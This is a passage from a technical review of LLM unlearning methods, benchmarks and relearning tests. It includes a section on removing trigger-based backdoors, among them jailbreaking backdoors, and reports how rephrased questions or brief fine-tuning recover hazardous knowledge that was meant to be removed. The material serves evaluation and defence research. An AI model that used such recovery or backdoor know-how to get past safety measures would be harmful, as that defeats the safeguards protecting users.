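L_replace(θ) = −mean over the forget set of log p_θ(ỹ | x)

Unlearning can train the model to give a replacement for the original answer, which may be "I don't know" or a plausible wrong answer, such as a different birth year. The loss cannot fall below zero, and its gradient shrinks as the model learns the replacement, so the updates don't grow out of control. The original answer becomes less likely only because the replacement becomes more likely.

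It is easy to teach a model to refuse, but the refusals often spread to other questions. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way also said "I don't know" to common-sense questions. Refusing also fails the formal goal, because a model that had never read about an invented author would usually guess. Training the model to give plausible wrong answers comes closer to that behaviour, but it teaches the model to state falsehoods, which is a poor outcome if the forget set concerns a real person.

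DPO combines both approaches. It raises the replacement's probability and lowers that of the original answer:

L_DPO(θ) = −(1/β) · mean over the forget set of log σ( β·r(ỹ) − β·r(y) )

where r(ỹ) and r(y) are the log-ratios of the two answers. Only the difference between them matters, so DPO is less insistent on one fixed sentence. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, tested this idea using IDK+AP, a method that trains directly on refusals for the forget set and normal answers for the retain set. IDK+AP damaged utility more than DPO did, and starting with a short period of DPO reduced the damage. They treat this as evidence about one pair of methods and not as a general recipe.

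A method called ELM trains the model to match the outputs that the original model gives when prompted to act as a novice in the subject. The developer doesn't have to write replacement answers, but the result depends on how well the model can imitate a novice.

### Scrambling the hidden states

*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) makes no direct use of the model's answers. It changes the hidden states at one layer l so that the later layers have nothing useful to work with:

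L_RMU(θ) = mean over the forget set of ‖h_θ(x) − c·u‖² + α · mean over the retain set of ‖h_θ(x) − h₀(x)‖²

Here h_θ(x) is the hidden state at layer l, and h₀(x) is the original model's hidden state at the same layer. The vector u is random but fixed throughout training, and c sets the length of the target. The first term pulls the hidden states for all forget texts towards this meaningless target. The second keeps the hidden states for retain texts where they were.

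*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced the approach together with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. In the first version, the method was called CUT. It took the hidden state for a prompt such as "You are a novice at penetration testing", subtracted the one for "You are an expert", and pushed the hidden states for the forget texts in that direction. RMU replaced this meaningful direction with a random one.

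The retain texts in those experiments came from Wikipedia. Retain texts more similar to the forget set worked less well, because training on them could restore the knowledge that the forget loss was removing. Using Wikipedia protects general knowledge better than it protects harmless biology.

RMU's target is a fixed point, so the method doesn't diverge as gradient ascent does, but it is sensitive to the choice of layer. Hidden states are longer vectors in deeper layers, and pulling them towards a short target makes training unstable. Ren and colleagues describe a variant that replaces c with a multiple of the original hidden state's length, which allowed the method to work at every layer.

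The CUT paper found that updating only layers l − 2, l − 1 and l is sufficient. This leaves every weight after layer l unchanged, so any knowledge stored there remains, although ordinary prompts on the subject no longer retrieve it. The repair therefore suppresses that knowledge almost by construction.

### Subtracting a task vector

The remaining method has no forget loss. The developer first trains a copy of the model further on the unwanted material, so that the copy becomes better at it. The change in the weights is the *task vector*:

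τ = θ_copy − θ₀

The developer then moves the original model the other way:

θ_new = θ₀ − λτ

In this formula, λ sets the size of the subtraction. If training moved a weight from 0.30 to 0.34 and λ is 1, the weight in the repaired model is 0.26. A weight that training did not move stays the same.

The method assumes that reversing the change a model undergoes when it learns more of something will remove what it already knows. There is little reason to expect this to hold exactly. The extra training also changes general features such as tone and format, and the subtraction reverses those changes too. One refinement trains several copies with different settings and keeps only the weight changes that have the same sign in every copy. Another, Ethos, splits the task vector into components and subtracts only those associated with the unwanted material.

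Task vectors may also leave much of the unwanted material in the model. Ren and colleagues cite experiments in which optimised prompts recovered more forgotten material after a task-vector repair than after gradient ascent. They suggest that a developer has to keep λ small to protect utility, which limits how much the subtraction can remove.

### How the surveys sort these methods

Ren and colleagues divide unlearning methods by whether their designers aim for removal or only for suppression. Other surveys sort by technique. *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses four groups: direct fine-tuning, changes to selected parts of the model, use of a second model, and changes to the input or output. Qiu and colleagues sort first by when the method acts (during training, after it, or while the model is running), and then by what the method's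 loss function compares.

| Method | Ren and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, NPO | removal | direct fine-tuning | after training, text | divergence from the original model |
| Replacement answer | suppression | direct fine-tuning | after training, text | rejection |
| RMU | suppression | selected parts | after training, activations | misaligned representations |
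| Task vector | removal | second model | after training, composite | – |

Other papers group the methods differently. *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024), an early survey, has groups for methods that change all the weights, those that change only some, those that introduce new architecture, and those that work on inputs and outputs. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) divides methods into data-centred, architecture-centred, parameter-centred, hybrid and other. It counts task vectors as parameter-centred, whereas Li and colleagues classify them by the second model that produces them.

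Of these divisions, only the one by intention bears directly on whether a repair is real, but it is also the least reliable guide to whether it is. Ren and colleagues conclude that gradient ascent and its variants usually suppress knowledge, whatever their designers intended. Their best evidence comes from hidden states for three kinds of TOFU question: forgotten, retained and never seen. The questions have the same style, so their hidden states start out similar. After unlearning, the retained and never-seen questions still lie close together, but the forgotten ones form a separate cluster. If the model had never met the forgotten authors, questions about them would lie near the never-seen ones, but the unlearned model still detects the forgotten material and fails in response to it.

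A simple behavioural test supports the same conclusion. When a tester puts a question about the unlearned material next to an ordinary one, the unlearned model tends to get the ordinary one wrong as well. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which only trains the model to make more errors when certain text is in the prompt.

The surveys also disagree about how thoroughly gradient ascent makes a model forget. Li and colleagues rate it "high" for robust forgetting and "low" for preserving utility, while Ren and colleagues regard its forgetting as often superficial. Both views may fit the same results, because a model that can't write a coherent sentence can't output information clearly even if it still stores it. Fan and colleagues found that GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO generally resist adversarial prompts better than RMU does, and suggest that this is because these methods damage the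 model's ability to write.

Qiu and colleagues prefer their own scheme partly because it separates how to change the weights from which weights to change. RMU's loss and its choice of three layers therefore appear in different places. This is more useful to someone designing a method, who could apply RMU's loss to other layers or use a different loss on the same layers. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* classifies repairs by the depth they actually reach, and finds that none of the families it reviews achieves true forgetting. For someone deciding whether to trust a repaired model, that depth matters more than the intention or the technique.

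### Backdoor removal as unlearning

Backdoor removal fits the definition of unlearning well, with the attacker's poisoned data as the forget set. When the defender knows the trigger, the methods also match. Overwrite fine-tuning (OSFT) uses the replacement-answer loss with the trigger inserted into the prompt x. ProtoPurify, which weakens the parts of a weight change that resemble known backdoors, is a selective form of task-vector subtraction.

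A defender who doesn't know the trigger has no forget set, and so no examples on which to compute the forget loss. Minimising the retain loss alone is ordinary fine-tuning on clean data, which did little against jailbreaking backdoors in BackdoorLLM. Several methods that don't need the trigger create an artificial forget set instead. BEEAR searches for a shift in the hidden states that acts like the trigger, BD-VAX plants new backdoors for which the defender has the poisoned examples, and CROW perturbs the input embeddings. These methods work only to the extent that the substitute resembles the real forget set.

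Knowledge unlearning and backdoor removal also differ in what should replace the unwanted answer. In knowledge unlearning, nobody knows exactly what the model would have said if it had never been trained on the forget set. With a backdoor, running the same prompt without the trigger gives the normal answer. The attacker's response may also be harmless in itself, such as a polite refusal, so the repair has to stop the trigger from causing that response while leaving the model able to give it when appropriate.

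*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* calls backdoors the unlearning target most resistant to gradient-based methods, because the link between trigger and behavior is "structurally embedded". This is too strong as a claim about suppression, since OSFT, a gradient-based method, cut the attack success rate on insult backdoors to almost zero when the trigger was known. The claim is more plausible for unknown triggers or for complete removal, which the survey considers necessary for backdoors.

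Unlearning could help against jailbreaking backdoors, in which a trigger switches off a model's refusals. If a developer could remove the dangerous knowledge itself, the model could not reveal it even when triggered. This would require a forget set for the knowledge but not for the trigger. It would not help against harmful requests that require no special knowledge, such as writing a threatening letter.

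### Which methods are still competitive

Recent comparisons mostly favour RMU and SimNPO, with plain gradient ascent and GradDiff remaining as baselines. In the 2026 version of their study, Fan and colleagues tested twelve methods for removing hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. RMU best balanced forgetting and utility. SimNPO did best among the methods that train the model to diverge from the original, and DPO did best among those that train it to refuse. SimNPO caused more forgetting than RMU but also reduced utility more.

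*OpenUnlearning* (2025), a shared testing framework, had earlier ranked SimNPO first and RMU second among eight methods on TOFU. NPO was far behind, and GradDiff came last because it overshot the retrained model. *TULIP* (2026), which proposes a newer method, still uses GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and RMU as baselines. Neither the Fan comparison nor the OpenUnlearning one includes task vectors, so it is unclear how they now rank.

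*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) compared five methods and found that models treated with RMU often revealed the least knowledge under adversarial prompts. But after RMU was used to remove cybersecurity knowledge from Llama-3-8B, the model's score on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test, fell from 60% to 23%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. General damage to the model probably explains much of its resistance in that case.

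How a team sets up RMU may matter as much as the choice of method. After biology unlearning with RMU, Fan and colleagues measured an MMLU score of 60% on the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, while Diamant and colleagues measured 40% on Llama-3-8B. The difference between the two versions may explain part of the gap, but *Learning What to Forget* (2026) identifies RMU as the clearest example of a method whose reported results depend on its settings. Choosing the wrong layer alone can change its score substantially.

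## How do benchmarks decide that something has been forgotten?

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) and *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compare each repaired model with a reference model trained without the forget set. *The WMDP Benchmark* and *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) have no reference model and instead check for wrong answers to questions about the unwanted subject.

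| Benchmark | What the model should forget | Size | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | facts about invented authors | 4,000 questions on 200 authors | yes |
| MUSE | news articles, or the Harry Potter books | 0.8 million tokens of news, 1.1 million of fiction | yes |
| WMDP | knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks | 3,668 multiple-choice questions | no |
| RWKU | famous people | 13,131 questions on 200 people, and 11,379 on related subjects | no |

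### TOFU

Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent the authors and write the questions and answers. In a first attempt the authors were too similar, with most birth years in the 1970s and book titles full of "echoes" and "shadows", so the team specified details such as birthplace and genre in advance. Because these people don't exist, a model can have learned about them only from the benchmark's own fine-tuning. That fine-tuning is short, so it takes little compute to produce the reference model by repeating it without the authors to be forgotten. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 authors.

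The main measure starts from the *truth ratio*, which compares wrong answers with a reworded version of the right one:

R = [ mean over wrong answers a′ of P(a′ | q)^(1/|a′|) ] / P(ã | q)^(1/|ã|)

Here q is the question, ã is the reworded right answer, and the power 1/|a| turns the probability of a whole answer into an average per token. One question is about the genre of Carmen Montenegro, who writes historical fiction. Suppose a model assigns an average probability of 0.8 to the tokens of "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction" and 0.4 to those of versions with other genres. Then R is 0.5, which suggests that the model has retained the answer. A model not trained on any text about her might assign 0.5 to both, so R would be 1. The right answer is reworded because fine-tuning may have inflated the probability of the exact sentence used in training.

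*Forget quality* compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model on the forget set with those of the reference model. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. A higher p-value is better. Comparing a Llama-2-7B trained on all the authors with its reference on the 10% forget set gave a p-value of 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹. None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues first tried reached 0.05 on the 1% task. On the larger tasks, the models with a high forget quality had become unusable.

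Forget quality can't be compared between tasks, because a p-value depends on the number of questions as well as the size of the gap. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) lists 40, 200 and 400 forget questions for the three tasks. If the largest gap between the two distributions is 20 percentage points, p is about 0.40 with 40 questions and about 0.0000002 with 400, so the same imperfect repair would pass the small task and fail the large one. A high p-value on the small task may mean only that the test had too little data to find a difference.

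TOFU's *model utility* is the harmonic mean of nine scores: three measures on each of three sets of questions, about the retained authors, real authors and general facts. One of the measures is ROUGE, the overlap in wording between the model's answer and the correct one. A single low score reduces a harmonic mean much more than an ordinary average. Eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.05 have a harmonic mean of 0.31 and an ordinary average of 0.81.

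Later work has adapted these measures to erasure requests that arrive one after another. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) calculates forget quality after the final request and over all the forget sets together, so a method scores lower if material it removed early on resurfaces.

### MUSE

MUSE uses real text: BBC articles published after August 2023 in one half, and the Harry Potter novels in the other, with a fan wiki as the retain set. (The paper gives the length of the novels as 1.1 million tokens in one place and 3.3 million in another.) For each half, Lee and colleagues chose a base model that had not trained on the material. They fine-tuned one copy on everything and another, the reference, on the retain set alone. They then set six criteria:

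1. *No verbatim memory.* The tester gives the opening of a passage and measures how closely the model's continuation matches the original.
2. *No knowledge.* The tester asks questions about the forget set and scores the answers with ROUGE.
3. *No privacy leakage.* An outsider should be unable to work out that the forget set was in the training data.
4. *Utility.* The model should still answer questions about the retain set.
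5. *Scalability.* Utility should hold up as the forget set grows, here to 3.3 million tokens of news.
6. *Sustainability.* It should also hold up over several requests in a row, here four.

The third criterion needs a *membership inference attack*, which guesses from how probable a model finds a text whether the model trained on it. The attack's AUC is 0.5 when it does no better than chance, and approaches 0 or 1 when it separates forgotten texts from unseen ones completely. The leakage score is

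PrivLeak = (AUC of the unlearned model − AUC of the reference) / AUC of the reference

On the news articles, the reference has an AUC of 0.47 and the original model has one close to 0, which gives a leakage of about −100%. An unlearned model with an AUC of 0.94 would get +100%, because it assigns the forgotten articles a suspiciously low probability. Either error reveals that the articles were in the training data.

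These are some of the results for news:

| Model | Verbatim memory | Knowledge of forget set | Privacy leakage | Knowledge of retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Reference | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 5.2 | 0 |
| NPO with retain loss | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
| Task vector | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8 | 55.8 |

The reference model scored 33.1 on questions about articles it had never read, because a fluent guess shares some words with the right answer. A score of zero is therefore a sign of damage, and gradient ascent scored zero on both these questions and the retain set. It also came closest to passing the privacy test, but that is of little use if the model can't answer any questions. After NPO, the model no longer recited the articles but could still answer most of the questions it could answer before, so the first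 two criteria need separate tests. The task vector changed almost nothing.

For the last two criteria, Lee and colleagues tested gradient ascent, NPO and their variants with a retain loss. The models' utility fell as the forget set grew, and it also fell with each new unlearning request.

### WMDP and RWKU

Each WMDP question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. According to *TULIP*, the version in current use has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, while the original paper reported 4,157 in total. The questions cover precursors and components of dangerous knowledge and leave out the most sensitive material, so that publishing them doesn't help an attacker.

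In the original paper, unlearning with CUT, the forerunner of RMU, lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. On that assumption, Zephyr knew 54% of the answers before unlearning and about 6% after it. On the cybersecurity questions it started at only 42.9%, which corresponds to knowing 24% of the answers, so there was much less to remove.

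Without a reference model, nobody knows what score to aim for. A model trained on ordinary biology but nothing hazardous could probably rule out some of the wrong options and score above the 25% expected from guessing. A drop to chance may therefore mean that the repair has removed harmless biology too. The results suggest that this happened with CUT, which lowered the overall MMLU score by only 1.5 points but sharply reduced scores in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the forget set.

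Some evidence supports using WMDP as a stand-in for more dangerous knowledge. Its developers withheld 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to publish, and models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

RWKU tests whether models can be made to forget facts about real people, such as Stephen King, that many models can already recall. The developer gets only the person's name and the model, with no text to forget or retain. Jin and colleagues suggest having the model write about the person and using that text as the forget set. The benchmark has 3,268 fill-in-the-blank questions, 2,879 ordinary questions and 6,984 adversarial ones, which use tricks such as role play. Unlearned models revealed more about the person on the adversarial and fill-in-the-blank questions than on the ordinary ones, so a benchmark with only ordinary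 questions would have overstated the forgetting.

Success is hard to define here. Maini and colleagues question what forgetting could mean for people who appear throughout the training data, and they expect erasure requests to come mostly from people who appear rarely. RWKU also requires a model to forget a person while keeping closely related facts, but what it should forget and what it should keep can overlap.

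Researchers also apply RWKU in different ways. *RepSelect* (2026) unlearns ten people together, using 801 passages about them. *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) unlearns one person at a time and averages the results over ten people. Jin and colleagues found that unlearning people in a batch is much harder and can make the model collapse, so the two papers' RWKU results are not comparable.

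### Small changes to the questions

Most benchmarks test forgetting and retention with separate questions. In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) found this design in 82% of 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and showed how much it can miss.

Researchers joined pairs of TOFU questions, one about a forgotten author and one about a retained author. A reference model gave a made-up answer to the first and a correct answer to the second. A model trained to refuse questions about the forgotten authors refused both. Another method, ECO, uses a classifier to detect forbidden questions, but in the published example it missed the forbidden one and both questions were answered correctly. Overall, both methods did far worse on the retained question when it was paired with a forgotten one. Gradient ascent did about as well on the retained question with or without the pairing, but it did worse than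 the other two methods when the question was asked alone.

On WMDP, the team replaced one *wrong* option in the MMLU questions that measure utility with "SARS-CoV-2", leaving the right answer in place. The original Zephyr-7B generally did slightly better with this change, but after RMU, overall accuracy dropped by 28%, to nearly the level of guessing. The model had apparently learned to fail whenever a word from the forget set appeared, which fits the findings of Ren and colleagues, so the usual MMLU score understates the damage.

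Changing how a question is asked can also bring the knowledge back. *OpenUnlearning* cites a study in which rewording the questions raised some unlearned models' scores tenfold. Thaker and colleagues cite a model that had unlearned Harry Potter through sentence completion but still answered multiple-choice questions about him.

Their most pointed example is a filter that involves no unlearning. It replaces any answer with a refusal if the question or the answer names an author the model is supposed to forget. The filter correctly handled at least 99.7% of the forget questions and every retain question.

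The filter scores well when a benchmark counts refusals, but it doesn't meet TOFU's own standard. Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed refusal differs from what the reference model would output and makes the truth ratio undefined. The WMDP and TOFU papers had also warned against relying on their tests alone. The objection is fairer as a criticism of how researchers use the benchmarks, because in many papers they cite WMDP or TOFU but still claim success based on these scores.

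Thaker and colleagues recommend that benchmarks hold back questions in formats that developers haven't seen and specify exactly which data to forget. They also recommend that papers state what an attacker can do, such as whether the attacker can download the weights. They suggest using membership inference attacks to measure what remains, but later tests raised doubts about these attacks as a measure.

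### Testing the tests

*OpenUnlearning* tested twelve measures on Llama-3.2-1B and the 10% TOFU task. The team trained 30 models on the forget set in various forms, such as biographies or reworded questions, and 30 on similar text that excluded it. *Faithfulness* is the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen model from the first group above one from the second, so 0.5 is chance level.

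For each measure, the team then took unlearned models that had passed and still had most of their utility. They rounded the weights to four bits, which adds no knowledge, and checked whether the score jumped back up. They also trained each unlearned model on the forget set and compared its recovery with the reference model's. If the reference model gains 0.2 and the unlearned model gains 0.5, the measure gets 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. A low result means that models had passed even though their knowledge came back unusually fast.

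| Measure | Faithfulness | After rounding | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Probability of a reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Min-K membership attack | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

*Extraction strength*, which depends on how much of an answer the tester must supply before the model completes the rest word for word, did best overall. The truth ratio was the most faithful but did badly after relearning. Both results can hold because the faithfulness test uses only models that learned the facts normally or never saw them. An unlearned model may fit neither group, since it may still hold the facts but suppress them. The truth ratio can therefore distinguish knowledge from ignorance quite well but fail to distinguish suppression from ignorance, the distinction that matters most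 for a repair.

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) extended this audit to 20 measures and 150 unlearned models and found a flaw in its formula for robustness. The formula counts any fall in a score as robustness, but rounding the weights can lower a model's ROUGE score by making its writing worse, regardless of what knowledge it retains. The paper proposes a version that penalises both rises and falls. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) has since applied the same two kinds of check to models that also process images.

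### Why rankings change

*OpenUnlearning* gave each method 27 tuning trials and ranked the methods by the harmonic mean of three scores. SimNPO ranked first and RMU second.

| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Harmonic mean | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
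| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.59 |

I calculated the last column from the paper's scores. Ranking by it would move GradDiff from last place among the eight methods to second. The harmonic mean is the better choice here because it prevents GradDiff's forgetting, which goes far beyond the reference's, from offsetting an almost complete privacy failure. But it makes the ranking depend heavily on the privacy score. NPO nearly matches SimNPO in utility, beats it in forgetting, and falls behind only on privacy. The privacy score comes from four membership attacks, the kind of measure that did worst in the paper's robustness tests. I therefore trust the exact order of the methods above GradDiff less than the finding that GradDiff overshoots.

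### What a model test leaves out

The 2026 surveys give reasons for caution about all these results. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* concludes that current evaluations rely on proxies and don't verify that the information is no longer in the model. *Unlearning in LLMs* lists formal guarantees of forgetting among the open problems. In their review of research up to August 2026, Xu and colleagues find that reported outcomes depend on how researchers construct the target, which data they retain and how they test for recovery.

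They also point out that a language model is often only one part of a product. Suppose a clinic's assistant has learned a patient's history during fine-tuning and has also saved notes from her appointments. Unlearning may remove the history from the weights, but the assistant can still look up the notes, and a later update might train on them. Copies can also survive in search indexes, caches and the records of other agents. Xu and colleagues therefore conclude that testing the model alone cannot show that information has been removed from such a system. Someone has to trace the copies, delete them and check again after later updates. Under their rule, a claim of removal is unsupported if any test is missing, even if the system passed all the others.

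Proving removal to an outsider is harder still. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) argues that even retraining from scratch can't prove removal to someone who has to take the developer's word for it. The paper proposes designing unlearning methods to produce evidence others can check.

### What a repair costs a model that was never poisoned

Benchmarks can also give a wrong estimate of how much utility a model loses from removing a fault. The usual method is to measure utility before and after the repair and attribute the loss to removing the fault, but some of that loss might occur in any model that went through the same procedure.

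In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) tested this on image classifiers with backdoors. For each poisoned model, they trained a twin with the same recipe, random seed and training schedule but at most ten poisoned images, too few to plant a working backdoor. They then put both models through the same defence. The twin's loss is called the "tare", after the weight of an empty container, which a scale subtracts.

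The poisoned models lost an average of 2.34 percentage points of accuracy across seven defences against the BadNets attack, and the twins lost 1.98. The average excludes an eighth defence, which wrecked the twins. Plain fine-tuning lowered the twin's accuracy by only 0.13 points, while a method called I-BAU lowered it by 5.70, more than the 3.85 points the poisoned model lost.

Most of the reported loss therefore can't simply be attributed to removing a backdoor, since models with no backdoor lost nearly as much. The poisoned models lost 0.36 points more than their twins, but they had also started 2.06 points lower, so the gap after the defence was 2.42 points. Xu, Xu and Zhu say their data can't determine which part of this gap is due to removal, and they report both 0.36 and 2.42.

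The starting model can even make a defence that lowers accuracy appear to raise it. BackdoorBench, a widely used benchmark for image classifiers, never lowers the learning rate when it trains the victim models for three of its sixteen attacks. This leaves those models undertrained, so fine-tuning improves them whether or not they have a backdoor. For one of these attacks, WaNet, three defences raised the twins' accuracy by an average of 1.84 points. When the team corrected only the learning-rate schedule, the same defences lowered it by an average of 0.78 points.

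These figures may not carry over to language models, but the problem probably does, since Bouger and colleagues also blamed extra training for their models' lower MMLU scores. A twin for BackdoorLLM would be a model fine-tuned on the same prompts without the triggers or the attacker's responses, which takes little compute with LoRA. In TOFU and MUSE, the reference model could serve as the twin. Researchers still usually measure utility loss against the model before unlearning. Running the same unlearning procedure on the reference model would show how much of that loss is unrelated to forgetting.

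## Does unlearned knowledge come back?

Unlearned knowledge usually comes back after a little further training. In several experiments it returned even though the new training text contained none of the missing answers, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. How much returns depends on the unlearning method and on how the tester sets up the further training, so a badly chosen test can make a weak method look durable.

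### The relearning test and its controls

In a *relearning test*, the tester briefly trains the unlearned model on some text, the *relearning set*, and then retests it on the unlearned knowledge. A higher score alone doesn't prove that the knowledge was still in the weights, because the training may have taught the model the answers from scratch.

Giving a retrained reference model the same training shows how much of the unlearned model's gain is new learning. Suppose the unlearned model goes from 5% correct answers to 60%. If the reference reaches 55%, the training mostly taught the answers. If the reference reaches only 10%, nearly all of the gain came from knowledge still in the unlearned model's weights.

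A tester without a reference model can instead train the unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts and ask only about the others. This works only if the facts are independent. Learning an author's birthplace may help a model guess her nationality, but not her exact date of birth. Training the original model on the same text also helps, because its score on the held-out facts shows roughly how much there is to recover.

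### From Harry Potter to held-out names

*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) examines "Who's Harry Potter", a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that Eldan and Russinovich trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The training text used generic terms in place of the books' own names and terms. GPT-4 rated how familiar each model seemed with the books, and the retrained model scored 77% lower than the original.

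Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned model and the original on 800 or 8,000 sentences from the first three Harry Potter books, about 1% and 10% of the series. With 8,000 sentences, the unlearned model nearly matched the original's score before fine-tuning, but scored lower than the original after the same fine-tuning. They did not include a control model without the knowledge. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that the three books directly answer some of the test questions, such as who Harry's friends are.

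Two other results from Lynch and colleagues are easier to interpret because they involve no retraining. The unlearned model did better than the original on short-answer trivia about the books. A linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's hidden states, was as accurate on easy two-choice questions for the unlearned model as for the original.

Hu and colleagues designed relearning sets that left the answers out. In one experiment, they used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5, a small model, forget ten of TOFU's invented authors. They then chose one book by each author, trained the model on questions about the authors that never mentioned that book, and asked for the missing titles. One author had written "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". The original model could name the second book, while the unlearned model answered "Tensor Law". After training on questions that mentioned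 only the first book, the model answered "Le Petit Sultan" again. In another experiment, the team removed every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" from the relearning set, and a model that had unlearned Harry Potter still recovered Hermione's name.

The success rate exceeded 70% in both experiments when the unlearning had been brief, but recovery was harder after longer unlearning. Relearning for longer didn't always help. In the TOFU experiment, the success rate fell again after about 40 steps, so a tester who measured it only at the end could have missed the recovery.

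Training on related public text also brought back unlearned knowledge. One model had memorised passages from a Harry Potter novel and then unlearned them. After training on general descriptions of the main characters, with no text from the novel, it could recite unlearned text again.

Even fine-tuning on unrelated text may bring unlearned knowledge back. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports that Łucki and colleagues almost completely undid unlearning by fine-tuning on a few unrelated examples. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) describes two of Łucki and colleagues' set-ups, one with 10 examples from the forget set and one with 1,000 from the retain set. The retain examples are better evidence that the knowledge was only suppressed, because they contain little about the forgotten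 material, though the ten forget examples can also teach no more than the few facts they contain.

### Training on some facts, testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, turned held-out facts into a systematic test. They start from a strict definition of removal. Take a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If Y is the right answer and U(θ) are the weights after unlearning, the method has removed the fact only if

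I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is the mutual information, which measures how much the weights reveal about the answer. Had the right answer been 1949, the unlearned weights would have been no different, apart from chance.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They unlearn five groups of 157 facts, retrain the model on four of the groups, and ask about the fifth. Their measure is

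recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

They applied this mainly to Llama-3-8B with three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient difference, and training on wrong answers. Three of the fact collections came from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. To make the test harder to pass by accident, they used plain text to unlearn the facts but multiple-choice questions to retrain and test the model.

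For all three collections, every method that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5% had a recovery rate of at least 88%. When the team made RMU so aggressive that accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%, retraining still brought back most of the years, so the need to protect other knowledge doesn't explain the high recovery rates.

The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge comes back because it counts lucky guesses. Suppose the original model scores 60% on four-option questions. An unlearned model with no knowledge left would score 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 42%. A recovery rate of 88% corresponds to a score of 53%, or about 79% of the original model's lead over guessing, so most of the knowledge still comes back.

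The fourth collection was random birth years for invented people, which the model learned through fine-tuning. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but fell below 35% for the other two methods. If the original model scored near 100%, that means an accuracy of at most about 35%. A model that had never seen the birth years reached 31.2% after the same retraining, so these two methods may have removed nearly all of the knowledge. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds facts superficially, which makes them easier to remove. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which also add their facts through fine-tuning, make unlearning look more durable than it would be for knowledge from pretraining.

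The team also checked that the test can detect knowledge known to be in the model. They taught a model random birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. They then unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy on these fell to 35%, and retraining on other unlearned birthdays raised it to 83%.

A low recovery rate is weaker evidence that knowledge was removed than a high rate is that it was only hidden. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on some facts might not recover the others. The test also needs independent facts, so it can't easily measure whether a model has lost a general skill such as programming.

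### Forgetting that lasts, and damage that lasts

Stronger unlearning can stop knowledge from returning, but often by severely damaging the model. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) classifies outcomes by whether the forgotten material comes back and whether the rest of the model is damaged. Ideally, unlearning is irreversible and leaves everything else intact.

They gave Yi-6B, an open model, 100 unlearning requests in a row, covering scientific abstracts and computer code. They then trained it briefly on everything it had unlearned. The table shows the results for gradient ascent at three learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each step. The original model's accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

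| Learning rate of unlearning | Forget set, unlearned | Forget set, relearned | Retain set, unlearned | Retain set, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

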